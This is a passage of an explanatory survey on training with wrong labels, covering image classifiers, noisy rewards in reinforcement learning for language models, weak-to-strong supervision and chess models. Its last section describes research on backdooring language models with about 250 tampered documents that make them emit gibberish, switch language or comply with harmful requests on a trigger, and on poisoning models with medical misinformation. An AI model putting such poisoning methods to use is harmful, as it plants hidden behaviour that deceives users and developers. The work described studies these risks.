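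The results are compatible because the true label was slightly more common than any wrong label in all of Rolnick and colleagues' datasets, but not in Zhang and colleagues' fully random ones. Random labels are sometimes correct by chance, so with 100 random labels per correct one, a digit's true label makes up about 10.9% of its labels and each wrong label about 9.9%. Rolnick and colleagues also tested MNIST with 20 noisy labels per correct one and errors that favoured some wrong labels over others. Accuracy stayed close to its level for evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one, much as the theory of thresholds predicts.

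The amount of correct data differs too. Randomising 90% of CIFAR-10's labels leaves 5,000 untouched, whereas Rolnick and colleagues diluted the full 50,000. Their networks needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% on MNIST at a ratio of ten to one, and about 10,000 at fifty to one. This agrees well with the earlier calculation for random errors. At a ratio of $\alpha$ to one, the signal per label shrinks to $1/(1+\alpha)$ of its original size, so the total number of labels needed grows as $(1+\alpha)^2$ and the number of correct ones as $1+\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 10 to 50 should therefore require $51/11 \approx 4.6$ times as many correct labels, close to the observed increase of about five times.

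Zhang and colleagues trained until the networks had fitted practically every label. Rolnick and colleagues' networks could not do this, because the random labels were attached to extra copies of the same images, and a network can't give one image several different answers. In a check on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues gave the random labels to new images instead, which a network could in principle have memorised, and accuracy was essentially the same. They do not report how long they trained, so training may have stopped before the networks memorised these images.

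Larger networks tolerated the noise better. At 100 to 1 on MNIST, a network with no hidden layer reached only 40% accuracy. Size may also explain an odd result in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (Karr and Ruane, 2026), which used genetic sequences rather than images. Karr and Ruane trained four kinds of classifier to assign short stretches of DNA to one of three viruses, and changed a growing share of the training labels at random. The neural network became "inexplicably erratic". Its predictions swung sharply between an adenovirus and the COVID-19 virus, and it stopped predicting the SARS virus at much lower label error rates than a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) did. However, the network had only one hidden neuron per layer, so everything it used about a sequence had to pass through a single number. Karr and Ruane did not repeat the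 run, and they call the label results ambiguous, so the experiment is weak evidence about deep networks.

### Common patterns first, wrong labels later

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) investigated whether networks also memorise real data. They trained a network for one epoch (one pass through the training set) from 100 different random starting points. With real data, the network classified some images correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time. With random labels, how often it was right varied much less from image to image. If the network stored each image separately, all the images would be about equally hard to learn, so the easy images suggest that it was using patterns they shared.

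Arpit and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, and fell as they fitted the rest. As accuracy fell, imperceptible changes to the pixels could change the predicted class of more and more held-out images. The researchers take this as a sign that the network was switching to a more complicated function to fit the random labels.

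Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised and tracked its predictions for the mislabelled images. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of these images, even though it was being trained on the wrong labels. Later, it predicted the wrong labels instead.

The gradient $p_k - y_k$ explains most of this. Take 100 clear nines, 60 of them labelled 9 and the other 40 labelled at random as other digits. At the start the network gives every digit a probability of about 0.1. Each correct label pushes the score of nine up by 0.9 and each wrong label pushes it down by 0.1, for a net push of

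$$60 \times 0.9 - 40 \times 0.1 = 50$$

The push acts on the strokes that all nines share, so the network soon learns them. Once it gives nine a probability of 0.6, the correct labels push up by $60 \times 0.4 = 24$ and the wrong ones push down by $40 \times 0.6 = 24$. The two balance, so the shared strokes cannot lower the loss any further. The network can still lower it by using details peculiar to single images, such as a stray speck of ink, and with spare parameters it can slowly learn to associate each speck with a wrong label.

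Liu and colleagues prove that even a linear classifier goes through both phases. Their proof is for two clusters of points, with almost as many input dimensions as examples and some of the labels replaced at random. Half of the replacements are correct by chance, so most labels remain correct. The proof therefore does not cover cases where most labels are wrong.

### Stopping early

If a network learns the common patterns first, a developer can use early stopping, which means ending training before the network memorises the wrong labels. Developers usually track accuracy on held-out examples and keep the version of the network that did best. This works even if the held-out labels contain evenly spread random errors, because such errors lower every version's score but, on average, don't change the versions' ranking.

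The benefit of early stopping depends on how much there is to memorise. With true labels, Zhang and colleagues saw no gain from it on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet without regularisation, the best accuracy during training was 63.16%, against 59.80% at the end. They chose the best point using the test images, so the real gain would probably be a little smaller.

Dropout and changes to the loss are alternatives to stopping training early. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout considerably slowed the fitting of random labels without lowering accuracy on real data, which qualifies Zhang and colleagues' more sceptical view of regularisation. Liu and colleagues continued training but added a term to the loss that keeps the network's output for each image close to a running average of its earlier outputs. On CIFAR-10, this raised test accuracy from 82% to 89% with 40% of the labels randomised, and from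 54% to 74% with 80% randomised. The gain was smaller, from 69.1% to 72.9%, on Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs labelled from the surrounding web text, of which an estimated 38.5% are mislabelled. One likely reason is that errors from web text are less evenly spread across classes than random ones.

Early stopping does not help with systematic errors. If clerks labelled most open-topped nines as fours, these images would share both a visible feature and a wrong label. Their gradients would add up, as they do for a correct pattern, and the network would learn the mistake as a rule. Learning it would also raise the network's score on held-out images labelled by the same clerks. Networks tend to learn rare patterns after common ones, so a developer who stopped training very early might get a network that still read open-topped nines as nines. But that network would also miss rare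 patterns that are correct, such as the barred seven, and the held-out scores would give the developer no reason to stop there.

### Finding wrong labels automatically

Once a network has fitted the wrong labels in its training data, a developer cannot find them by checking where its predictions differ from the recorded labels. The network gives each recorded label a probability close to one, so the loss and gradient are close to zero and the prediction matches the label, exactly as for a correct example. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the change on the worst set of labels in CIFAR-10N. It reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. The loss had an AUC of 0.98 after two epochs and 0.76 after 40, when the network reproduced 99%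 of the wrong labels.

One remedy is to record each example's loss during training and flag the examples that the network was slow to fit. This assumes that wrong labels take longer to learn than right ones, but an unusual image with a correct label can also take a long time to learn.

*Confident Learning* (2019) checks labels using networks that weren't trained on them. The developer splits the data into, say, four parts and uses a network trained on three of them to predict the fourth, repeating this until every example has a prediction. For each class, the method averages the probability that the networks give to that class on examples labelled with it. It flags an example as suspect when the example's probability for some other class reaches that class's average. The method assumes that training on errors in one part of the data doesn't lead the networks to make the same errors in another.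 This holds for scattered errors but not for mistakes that labellers make consistently.

Li and colleagues' own method, the label-swap audit, needs only the final network and its training examples. The gradient for each parameter in a layer combines the signal entering the layer, which depends on the image, with a returning error signal, which depends on the label. Fitting a label shrinks the gradient but largely preserves its pattern across the parameters. The audit therefore divides the sizes of an example's gradients by their total and compares the resulting pattern with the average pattern for each class. It then gives the example the label of the most similar other class, recomputes the pattern and flags the example if the new label fits better than the recorded one. A cat image labelled as a dog combines a cat's signals with a dog's errors, so it matches neither average well until the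 audit relabels it as a cat. The averages come from the recorded labels, so the method assumes that enough of these are correct to give each class a recognisable pattern.

The table compares the two methods on labels with natural errors, and on one set that Li and colleagues treat as clean. CIFAR-100N is a version of CIFAR-10N with 100 classes. CIFAR-10H here uses the label from one randomly chosen annotator per image. Food-101N has photographs of dishes, labelled by the search term that found them.

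| Labels | Actually wrong | Flagged by confident learning | Share of those flags correct | Flagged by label-swap | Share of those flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, worst set | 39.4% | 34.3% | 93% | 28.9% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 34.7% | 84% | 19.2% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10H | 5.2% | 4.1% | 83% | 1.4% | 89% |
| Food-101N | 19.2% | 19.8% | 46% | 13.1% | 74% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0% | 4.6% | – | 1.0% | – |

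Confident learning finds more of the errors in most of these sets, but label-swap raises fewer false alarms. The difference was larger when Li and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class to one related class, a mild imitation of systematic error. Confident learning's AUC was 0.69 and label-swap's was 0.94, although the true label still had a majority in every class. On text, label-swap averaged only 0.72. The paper is a preliminary version and label-swap's inventors ran the comparisons, so the advantage needs independent confirmation.

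The flags are still useful for choosing which examples to remove before retraining. After 40 epochs on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, the network had a test accuracy of 72.1%. Retraining without the flagged examples raised this to 89.1% when label-swap flagged them and 90.5% when confident learning did. In Li and colleagues' tests, removing the same number of randomly chosen examples changed accuracy by less than two points.

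These methods can't replace a person who checks the labels. More than half of the images that confident learning flagged in Food-101N were correctly labelled, so deleting every flagged image would remove correct and possibly unusual examples. Label-swap suggested the true class for 39% to 93% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset. It also did worst on images that people find harder to label, where help is most needed. In CIFAR-10H, 62% of the wrong labels were on images that at least a tenth of annotators had misjudged, and the audit found no more than 18% of these errors, compared with 39% of the others.

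A mistake that most annotators make is even worse, because all these methods check a label by comparing it with the other labels. If most open-topped nines are labelled 4, the methods flag the few labelled 9, and a developer who accepted the flags would remove the few correct labels. Only a source that does not depend on reading the image, such as the printed string on the form, can show which label is correct.

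## Experiments with wrong answers in language model training

When an image classifier trains on a wrong label, each step moves it towards predicting that label. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes its own answers, and the recorded answer only determines which of them earn a reward. A wrong recorded answer can therefore reinforce a mistake only if the model sometimes makes that mistake.

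### From a recorded answer to a parameter update

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the training program samples a group of answers from the model, typically 8 or 16. A checker extracts the final result from each one and compares it with the recorded answer, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program then turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how the answer did relative to its group:

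$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The gradient step makes every token of an answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule stops the program from changing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set amount, often 20% in either direction.

Suppose a model answers 12 × 13 eight times, giving 156 six times, 146 once and 166 once. If the recorded answer is correct, each 156 has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong answer has −1.73. If the recorded answer is misprinted as 146, the model's 146 has an advantage of +2.65 and all the others, including the six correct ones, have −0.38. If it is misprinted as 1,560, nothing matches, so all eight rewards are zero and the question has no effect on the model. Wrong recorded answers are therefore most harmful when they match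 answers the model already tends to give.

The checker can also make mistakes when the recorded answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. Checkers that compare answers by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. On MATH-500, a standard test of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Settings also make a large difference. Four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers written in equivalent forms.

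If $\rho_0$ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho_1$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1$$

When the two error rates are equal, $J$ is the factor $1-2q$ from the calculation for random label errors. Learning should slow down as $J$ falls, stop when $J$ is zero and reverse when it is negative. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 although the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards and learned nothing with half of them reversed, as expected from the formula. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4, so the error rate alone doesn't determine the outcome.

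### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that the recorded answers hardly seemed to matter when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Alibaba's model specialised in maths. Correct rewards improved its score on MATH-500 by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards by 21.4. The first version of their abstract also gave gains of 24.1 points from training on wrong recorded answers and 13.8 points from rewarding format alone.

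Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gain must come from something else. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping. Without clipping, random rewards would push each of the model's habits up as often as down. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12 before the pushing stops, but a token at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The limit therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones, and the model drifts towards what it already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing program code that nobody runs, and the share of its answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. This drift raises accuracy only if the habit is a good one. Random rewards often gave no gain on Llama3 or on OLMo2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and Shao and colleagues warn that large gains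 on Qwen may not reflect a real improvement in ability.

Other researchers suspected that Qwen had memorised the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes most of the gains to MATH-500 problems in Qwen's earlier training data. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of uncontaminated problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B but none in Llama or OLMo. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) objects that its own training problems do not appear among Qwen's listed sources. This does not rule out memorisation, because a model that has memorised the test problems can gain on them whatever problems it later trains on.

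The scores recorded before training are also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared those reported in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures and found discrepancies. They argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without it. If the starting score is too low, some of the measured gain may only reflect the model learning to present its answers properly.

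Memorisation can't explain everything. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems to compare two saved versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more curated and task-focused text. Both trained on the same sampled answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. When the earlier version had written them, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier version gained 0.6. *Exploration vs Exploitation* attributes gains from random rewards to the model's accuracy, since an accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for chance to reward, but that can't explain why two models given identical answers and rewards gained different amounts.

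In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Random tokens contain no arithmetic to learn, so the training must have brought out skills the model already had. The best-run figures need some caution, because choosing a run by its test score uses the correct answers. The average gains, which are much smaller, are better evidence.

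The effect also depends on the task. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), random and similarly uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle. Researchers still dispute the exact mechanism, but all the proposed explanations attribute the gain to the model's earlier training.

### Rechecking the wrong answers

Shao and colleagues' result for wrong recorded answers, unlike their result for random rewards, depends on the answers being wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked whether the answers were wrong. The dataset consisted of answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong, but eight in a random sample of 20 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers and the original answer key listed only one, while other answers were correct but in a form that the checker did not recognise.

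Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, list all valid answers to each problem, and removed every supposedly wrong answer that matched one of them. A second model looked for missed matches, and people inspected its decisions, finding no errors in a final sample of 100. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. If 16.4% were the true share of correct answers, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time, so some correct answers may have survived the filter. Any that remained would make wrong answers look less harmful than they are.

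Zhu and Kang then trained the same model on the cleaned set of wrong answers. Compared with training on correct answers, its score was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on problems from AIME, a harder American competition, and 8.5 lower on problems from AMC, an easier one. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. In Shao and colleagues' original figures, training on wrong answers had scored about ten points higher than this format reward. Zhu and Kang's result suggests that the correct answers hidden in the dataset produced much of that advantage, and that the remaining benefit of training on wrong answers came mostly from practice in formatting.

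The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the correct ones. This makes sense, because the wrong answers were its own mistakes, which it could easily repeat. With one attempt per problem, it still did better than before training. With several attempts, it solved fewer problems than before, because training had narrowed its range of answers.

Random recorded answers had a worse effect. When Zhu and Kang used a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 as the answer to each problem, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This may be because only a lucky guess can match such an answer, and GRPO strongly reinforces a lone match, giving it an advantage of +3.87 in a group of 16. Random rewards are different because every answer is equally likely to receive one. Zhu and Kang therefore refute the claim about wrong answers but do not address the one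 about random rewards.

Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. BIRD is a dataset of questions in plain English, each with a matching database query. One researcher proposed corrections to a sample of 600 items and another verified them, which changed 372 items (62%). Zhu and Kang trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on each version, and the models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original. The test set's errors had been corrected separately, so a model could not gain by reproducing the annotators' mistakes. The result is strong evidence about data with this many errors, but the error rate is very high.

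### How far the results conflict

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They replaced a growing share of recorded answers with wrong ones in maths, science and puzzles about graphs. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models scored close to their results with clean data. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% wrong, but deteriorated on the graph puzzles from about 50%. Llama models deteriorated from about 50% in both maths and science.

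| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes, rechecked; human errors in database queries | The trained model's most common mistake in 96 attempts, as judged by an ordinary checker |
| Models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B for maths; five larger models for queries | Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Training problems | 12,769 in maths; 600 queries | Up to 2,048 per subject, all solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts |
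| Measure | One answer per problem, built from the most probable tokens | Average over 16 sampled answers |
| Main result | In maths, 1.5 points lost at 10% wrong answers and 9.8 at 100% | Close to clean results up to 30% in most settings |

Both studies use the same kind of wrong answers, so the type of error can't explain the difference. Much of the disagreement is about wording. A loss of 1.5 points at 10% corruption is "close to clean" on a graph where training adds 30 points, but Zhu and Kang describe it as a measurable drop and object to calling any error rate safe. Rahman and colleagues mostly ask whether the model still improves, and a model can improve by 20 points and still score nine points lower than it would have with correct answers.

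Two features of Rahman and colleagues' data probably made their models look more tolerant of wrong answers. They identified wrong answers with an ordinary checker, as Shao and colleagues did, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been correct. They also kept only problems that the model could already solve sometimes. The model can nearly always learn from the uncorrupted answers to such problems, whereas many questions in an unfiltered set are too hard or too easy to have any effect. Neither study tests these explanations. A fair comparison would train the same model separately on each dataset, with the same filter and recheck.

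The two studies disagree about the effect of heavy corruption in maths data. Rahman and colleagues' Qwen models still performed well when 70% of the answers were wrong, while Zhu and Kang found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers grew. Zhu and Kang's comparison is more useful for preparing training data, because the usual alternative to training on faulty answers is to correct them.

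### Why prior training matters

Rahman and colleagues investigated why Qwen tolerated wrong answers better than Llama. They trained each model on eight maths problems and recorded when its reward stopped rising. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving for 302 steps and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, while Llama-3.2-3B reached its maximum after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. When most of the answers in the training data were wrong, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast as with correct ones, which suggests that it was memorising answers rather than learning to work them out.

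Another language model judged whether the written reasoning supported the final answer. In maths, a much smaller share of Llama's correct answers had reasoning that led to them. A model that reaches an answer without a valid argument can learn to output any recorded answer, true or false. A model whose reasoning determines its answers needs a flawed argument to repeat a wrong one, and flawed arguments for different problems have less in common than sound ones. Training then rewards sound methods more consistently, much as it reinforces the strokes shared by all nines in an image classifier. This last step is an interpretation that the experiments do not test directly.

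Comparing two companies' models can't show that prior training is the cause, since the models differ in many ways. So Rahman and colleagues varied the prior training of a single model, Llama-3.2-3B. They trained some copies on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained all the copies on solutions to 43,500 problems, using either the full reasoning or only the final write-up. Finally, they applied RLVR with 70% of the recorded answers wrong. Copies without the extra mathematical text showed no meaningful improvement, whichever type of solution they had been trained on. Copies with the extra text improved modestly after training on the write-ups and most after training on the full reasoning.

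This is good evidence that prior training can make a model resistant to wrong answers, at least for one small model and one subject. It is less certain that sound reasoning contributed to the resistance, because the same changes improved both, and the judging model rated answers to only eight problems at each stage. The resistance came from a large body of additional text, most of it presumably correct, so the model did not correct the faulty answers unaided.

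### Corrections for an unreliable checker

The loss correction for class-dependent label errors has a counterpart in RLVR. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two versions. The backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde R$ with

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.29 and a reward of 0 to −0.14. A correct answer then receives $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$ on average, and a wrong one receives zero, as they would from a perfect checker. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its spread would cancel it exactly. It also becomes unstable when the two error rates add up to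 nearly 1, because it divides by 1 minus their sum.

The forward correction avoids the division. It multiplies the update for each accepted answer by $\rho_1$ and the update for each rejected answer by $\rho_1 - 1$. The average weight is zero for correct answers and $-(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)$ for wrong ones. Because the probabilities of all answers add up to one, making wrong answers less likely makes correct ones more likely. The correction needs only $\rho_1$, the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers, which a developer can estimate during training by sending a random share of the rejected answers to a second checker. With real checkers, it raised the average score on six maths benchmarks by about two points compared with uncorrected rule-based rewards.

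Both corrections assume the checker's error rates are the same for every question and every answer. Errors in the answer key violate this assumption badly. Suppose half the recorded answers are wrong, so the average rejection rate for correct answers is 0.5 and the forward weights are +0.5 and −0.5. If the errors were independent of the question, a correct answer would get each weight half the time and the two would cancel. But on a question with a wrong recorded answer, every correct answer gets −0.5 and every answer that matches the recorded mistake gets +0.5. The correction treats this question like all the others, so it trains the model to repeat the mistake.

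Cai and colleagues tested a case that breaks their assumption, using a simulated checker that rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. The forward correction raised the average score from 17.6% to 31.9%, compared with 20.3% for the untrained model. However, a correct answer still had at least a 55% chance of a reward in any format, against 20% for a wrong one, so the rewards always favoured correct answers, whereas they favour the mistake when the recorded answer is wrong. Zhu and Kang saw no consistent benefit from the forward correction in maths or on the database queries, even though they gave it the true error rates, and found that only rechecking the answers helped.

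### Rewards from a majority vote

A model can also train without any recorded answers. One method samples many answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one. Most of the rewards can be correct even when the most common answer is usually wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. If 16 attempts at a hard problem give the same wrong answer three times and 13 other wrong answers once each, the most common answer is wrong, but 13 of the 16 rewards are still right because those 13 answers correctly receive no reward. In that study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of AIME problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

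The gain comes from taking a vote over the model's own attempts, and it lasts only while the model's wrong answers differ from one another. Training makes the attempts more alike, so the vote becomes less informative. In one longer run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Rahman and colleagues report that one of their Qwen models worked out the right result for two science problems in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer to both, because all its attempts had come to agree on 0.

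A little outside information prevents much of this. In one of Gupta and Joshi's studies, providing correct answers for 20% of the problems stopped the collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another, a program that checks formal proofs tested the majority answers, and training then matched the results of training on correct recorded answers.

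### Weak supervisors and strong students

The best-known evidence that a model can exceed its supervision is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models in place of the people. A small model first learned a task from correct labels. It then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and a much larger pretrained model was fine-tuned on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels. They report the share of the gap that the student recovered:

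$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the large model.

The students consistently outperformed their supervisors on a range of language classification tasks. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, plain fine-tuning typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. An extra loss term that let the student keep its confident predictions when they differed from the labels raised this to nearly 80%. Plain fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

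Averaging can't explain most of this, because a small model's errors follow patterns. It comes mainly from prior knowledge. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about language, and the labels mostly determined which of its abilities it used. When training continued for too long, students began to copy the supervisor's mistakes, as the image classifiers did with wrong labels. Burns and colleagues also point out that the pretraining text contains many examples of people doing similar tasks, so the method may work less well for abilities that don't appear in human text.

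Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur made the condition for a gain precise in 2024. Let $t$ be the true answers, $w$ the supervisor's labels and $s$ the student's predictions, all as lists of numbers. Suppose the student picks the closest match to $w$ from a convex set of functions (one that contains every average of its members) and the truth belongs to that set. Then

$$\lVert s - t\rVert^2 \le \lVert w - t\rVert^2 - \lVert s - w\rVert^2$$

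By a version of Pythagoras' theorem, the student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the amount of their disagreement. If the student is flexible enough to reproduce every mistake the supervisor makes, the disagreement is zero and so is the guaranteed gain. It helps if the student's existing knowledge can express the truth but not the supervisor's errors.

Goel and colleagues (2025) found further support for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, where students gained more when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. They also found that different language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, which would shrink the benefit. Weak-to-strong generalisation is consistent with the narrower claim that a network can't undo errors it can learn as a rule, because pretraining in effect supplies a second dataset. It also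 shows that this second dataset need not contain labels for the task.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Chess is a cleaner case because the model has no outside knowledge to draw on. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on records of online games by players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

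They did so only when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most probable outputs. At temperature $\tau$, a move with probability $p_i$ is played with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the others make three different mistakes, with shares of 30%, 20% and 10%. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned these shares exactly plays the best move 40% of the time, like the average player. At 0.5, it does so 53% of the time. Near zero, it always does, so each move amounts to a majority vote among all the players in the data. Different players blunder in different ways, so the vote removes many of their mistakes.

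The gain here comes from averaging, which does not remove mistakes that most players share. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, the model at low temperature makes the same mistake every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety among these players' moves.

Several of the same researchers later distinguished this effect from two others in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), using artificial experts whose knowledge they controlled. When experts are reliable in different fields, a model can outperform all of them by learning which one to imitate in each context. It can also do so by combining facts that no single expert knew all of. Both effects require the correct information to be in the training data.

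## Experiments with small amounts of flawed text and with model-generated data

Most of the experiments above corrupted a large share of the answers, but flawed text may be only a tiny fraction of what a language model trains on. The calculation for open-topped nines suggests that good text may not dilute even this small amount, because the best prediction for a recognisable kind of input depends only on examples of that kind. Adding a million correctly labelled sevens wouldn't change how an ideal network classifies an open-topped nine.

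### Backdoors and the number of tampered documents

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, like the white square that makes a digit classifier output 0. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many tampered documents it takes to create a backdoor. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

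The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of them, including all the models of the two larger sizes, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power well. Under this rule, the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, trained on about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. Each training set also included 100, 250 or 500 tampered documents at random positions, which were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

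Souly and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The team tried only three amounts, so the minimum number needed could differ between model sizes, but only between 100 and 250 documents, while the amount of clean text varied far more.

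The example of the open-topped nines may explain why dilution failed. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, the model can learn what follows it only from tampered documents, however large the rest of the dataset is. It is still unclear how many gradient steps the model needs to learn the association. Souly and colleagues found some evidence that the number of steps matters. When they put more tampered examples in each batch, so that the model saw the same number of them in fewer steps, the attack needed more tampered examples to succeed.

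The researchers got similar results with a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German. They resumed training a half-trained open model, Pythia, which has 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of tampered examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on the number of tampered examples the model had trained on. In the fine-tuning tests, they tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed.

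All of these behaviours are simple. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviours need more documents, or whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that commercial models go through. The backdoor might not survive, because further training on clean text gradually weakened the German one.

### False medical claims among true ones

False claims about vaccines differ from a secret trigger because the training text also contains plenty of true statements about vaccines. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of The Pile, a public collection of training text, with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make models more likely to repeat medical errors. The models were small by current standards, with 1.3 and 4 billion parameters,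 trained on 31.4 and 104.7 billion tokens respectively, according to the study's supplement.

The lowest dose of misinformation had a modest effect. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation, about 2,000 articles, led to 4.8% more harmful content. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the answers at this dose contained incorrect information, but the increase is a more useful figure because a small model trained on clean text also makes medical mistakes. TechSpot also reports more harmful answers on medical subjects that the false articles did not target.

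The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical language models, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the problem. The benchmarks are largely multiple-choice exam questions, whereas the harm appeared in passages that the models wrote.

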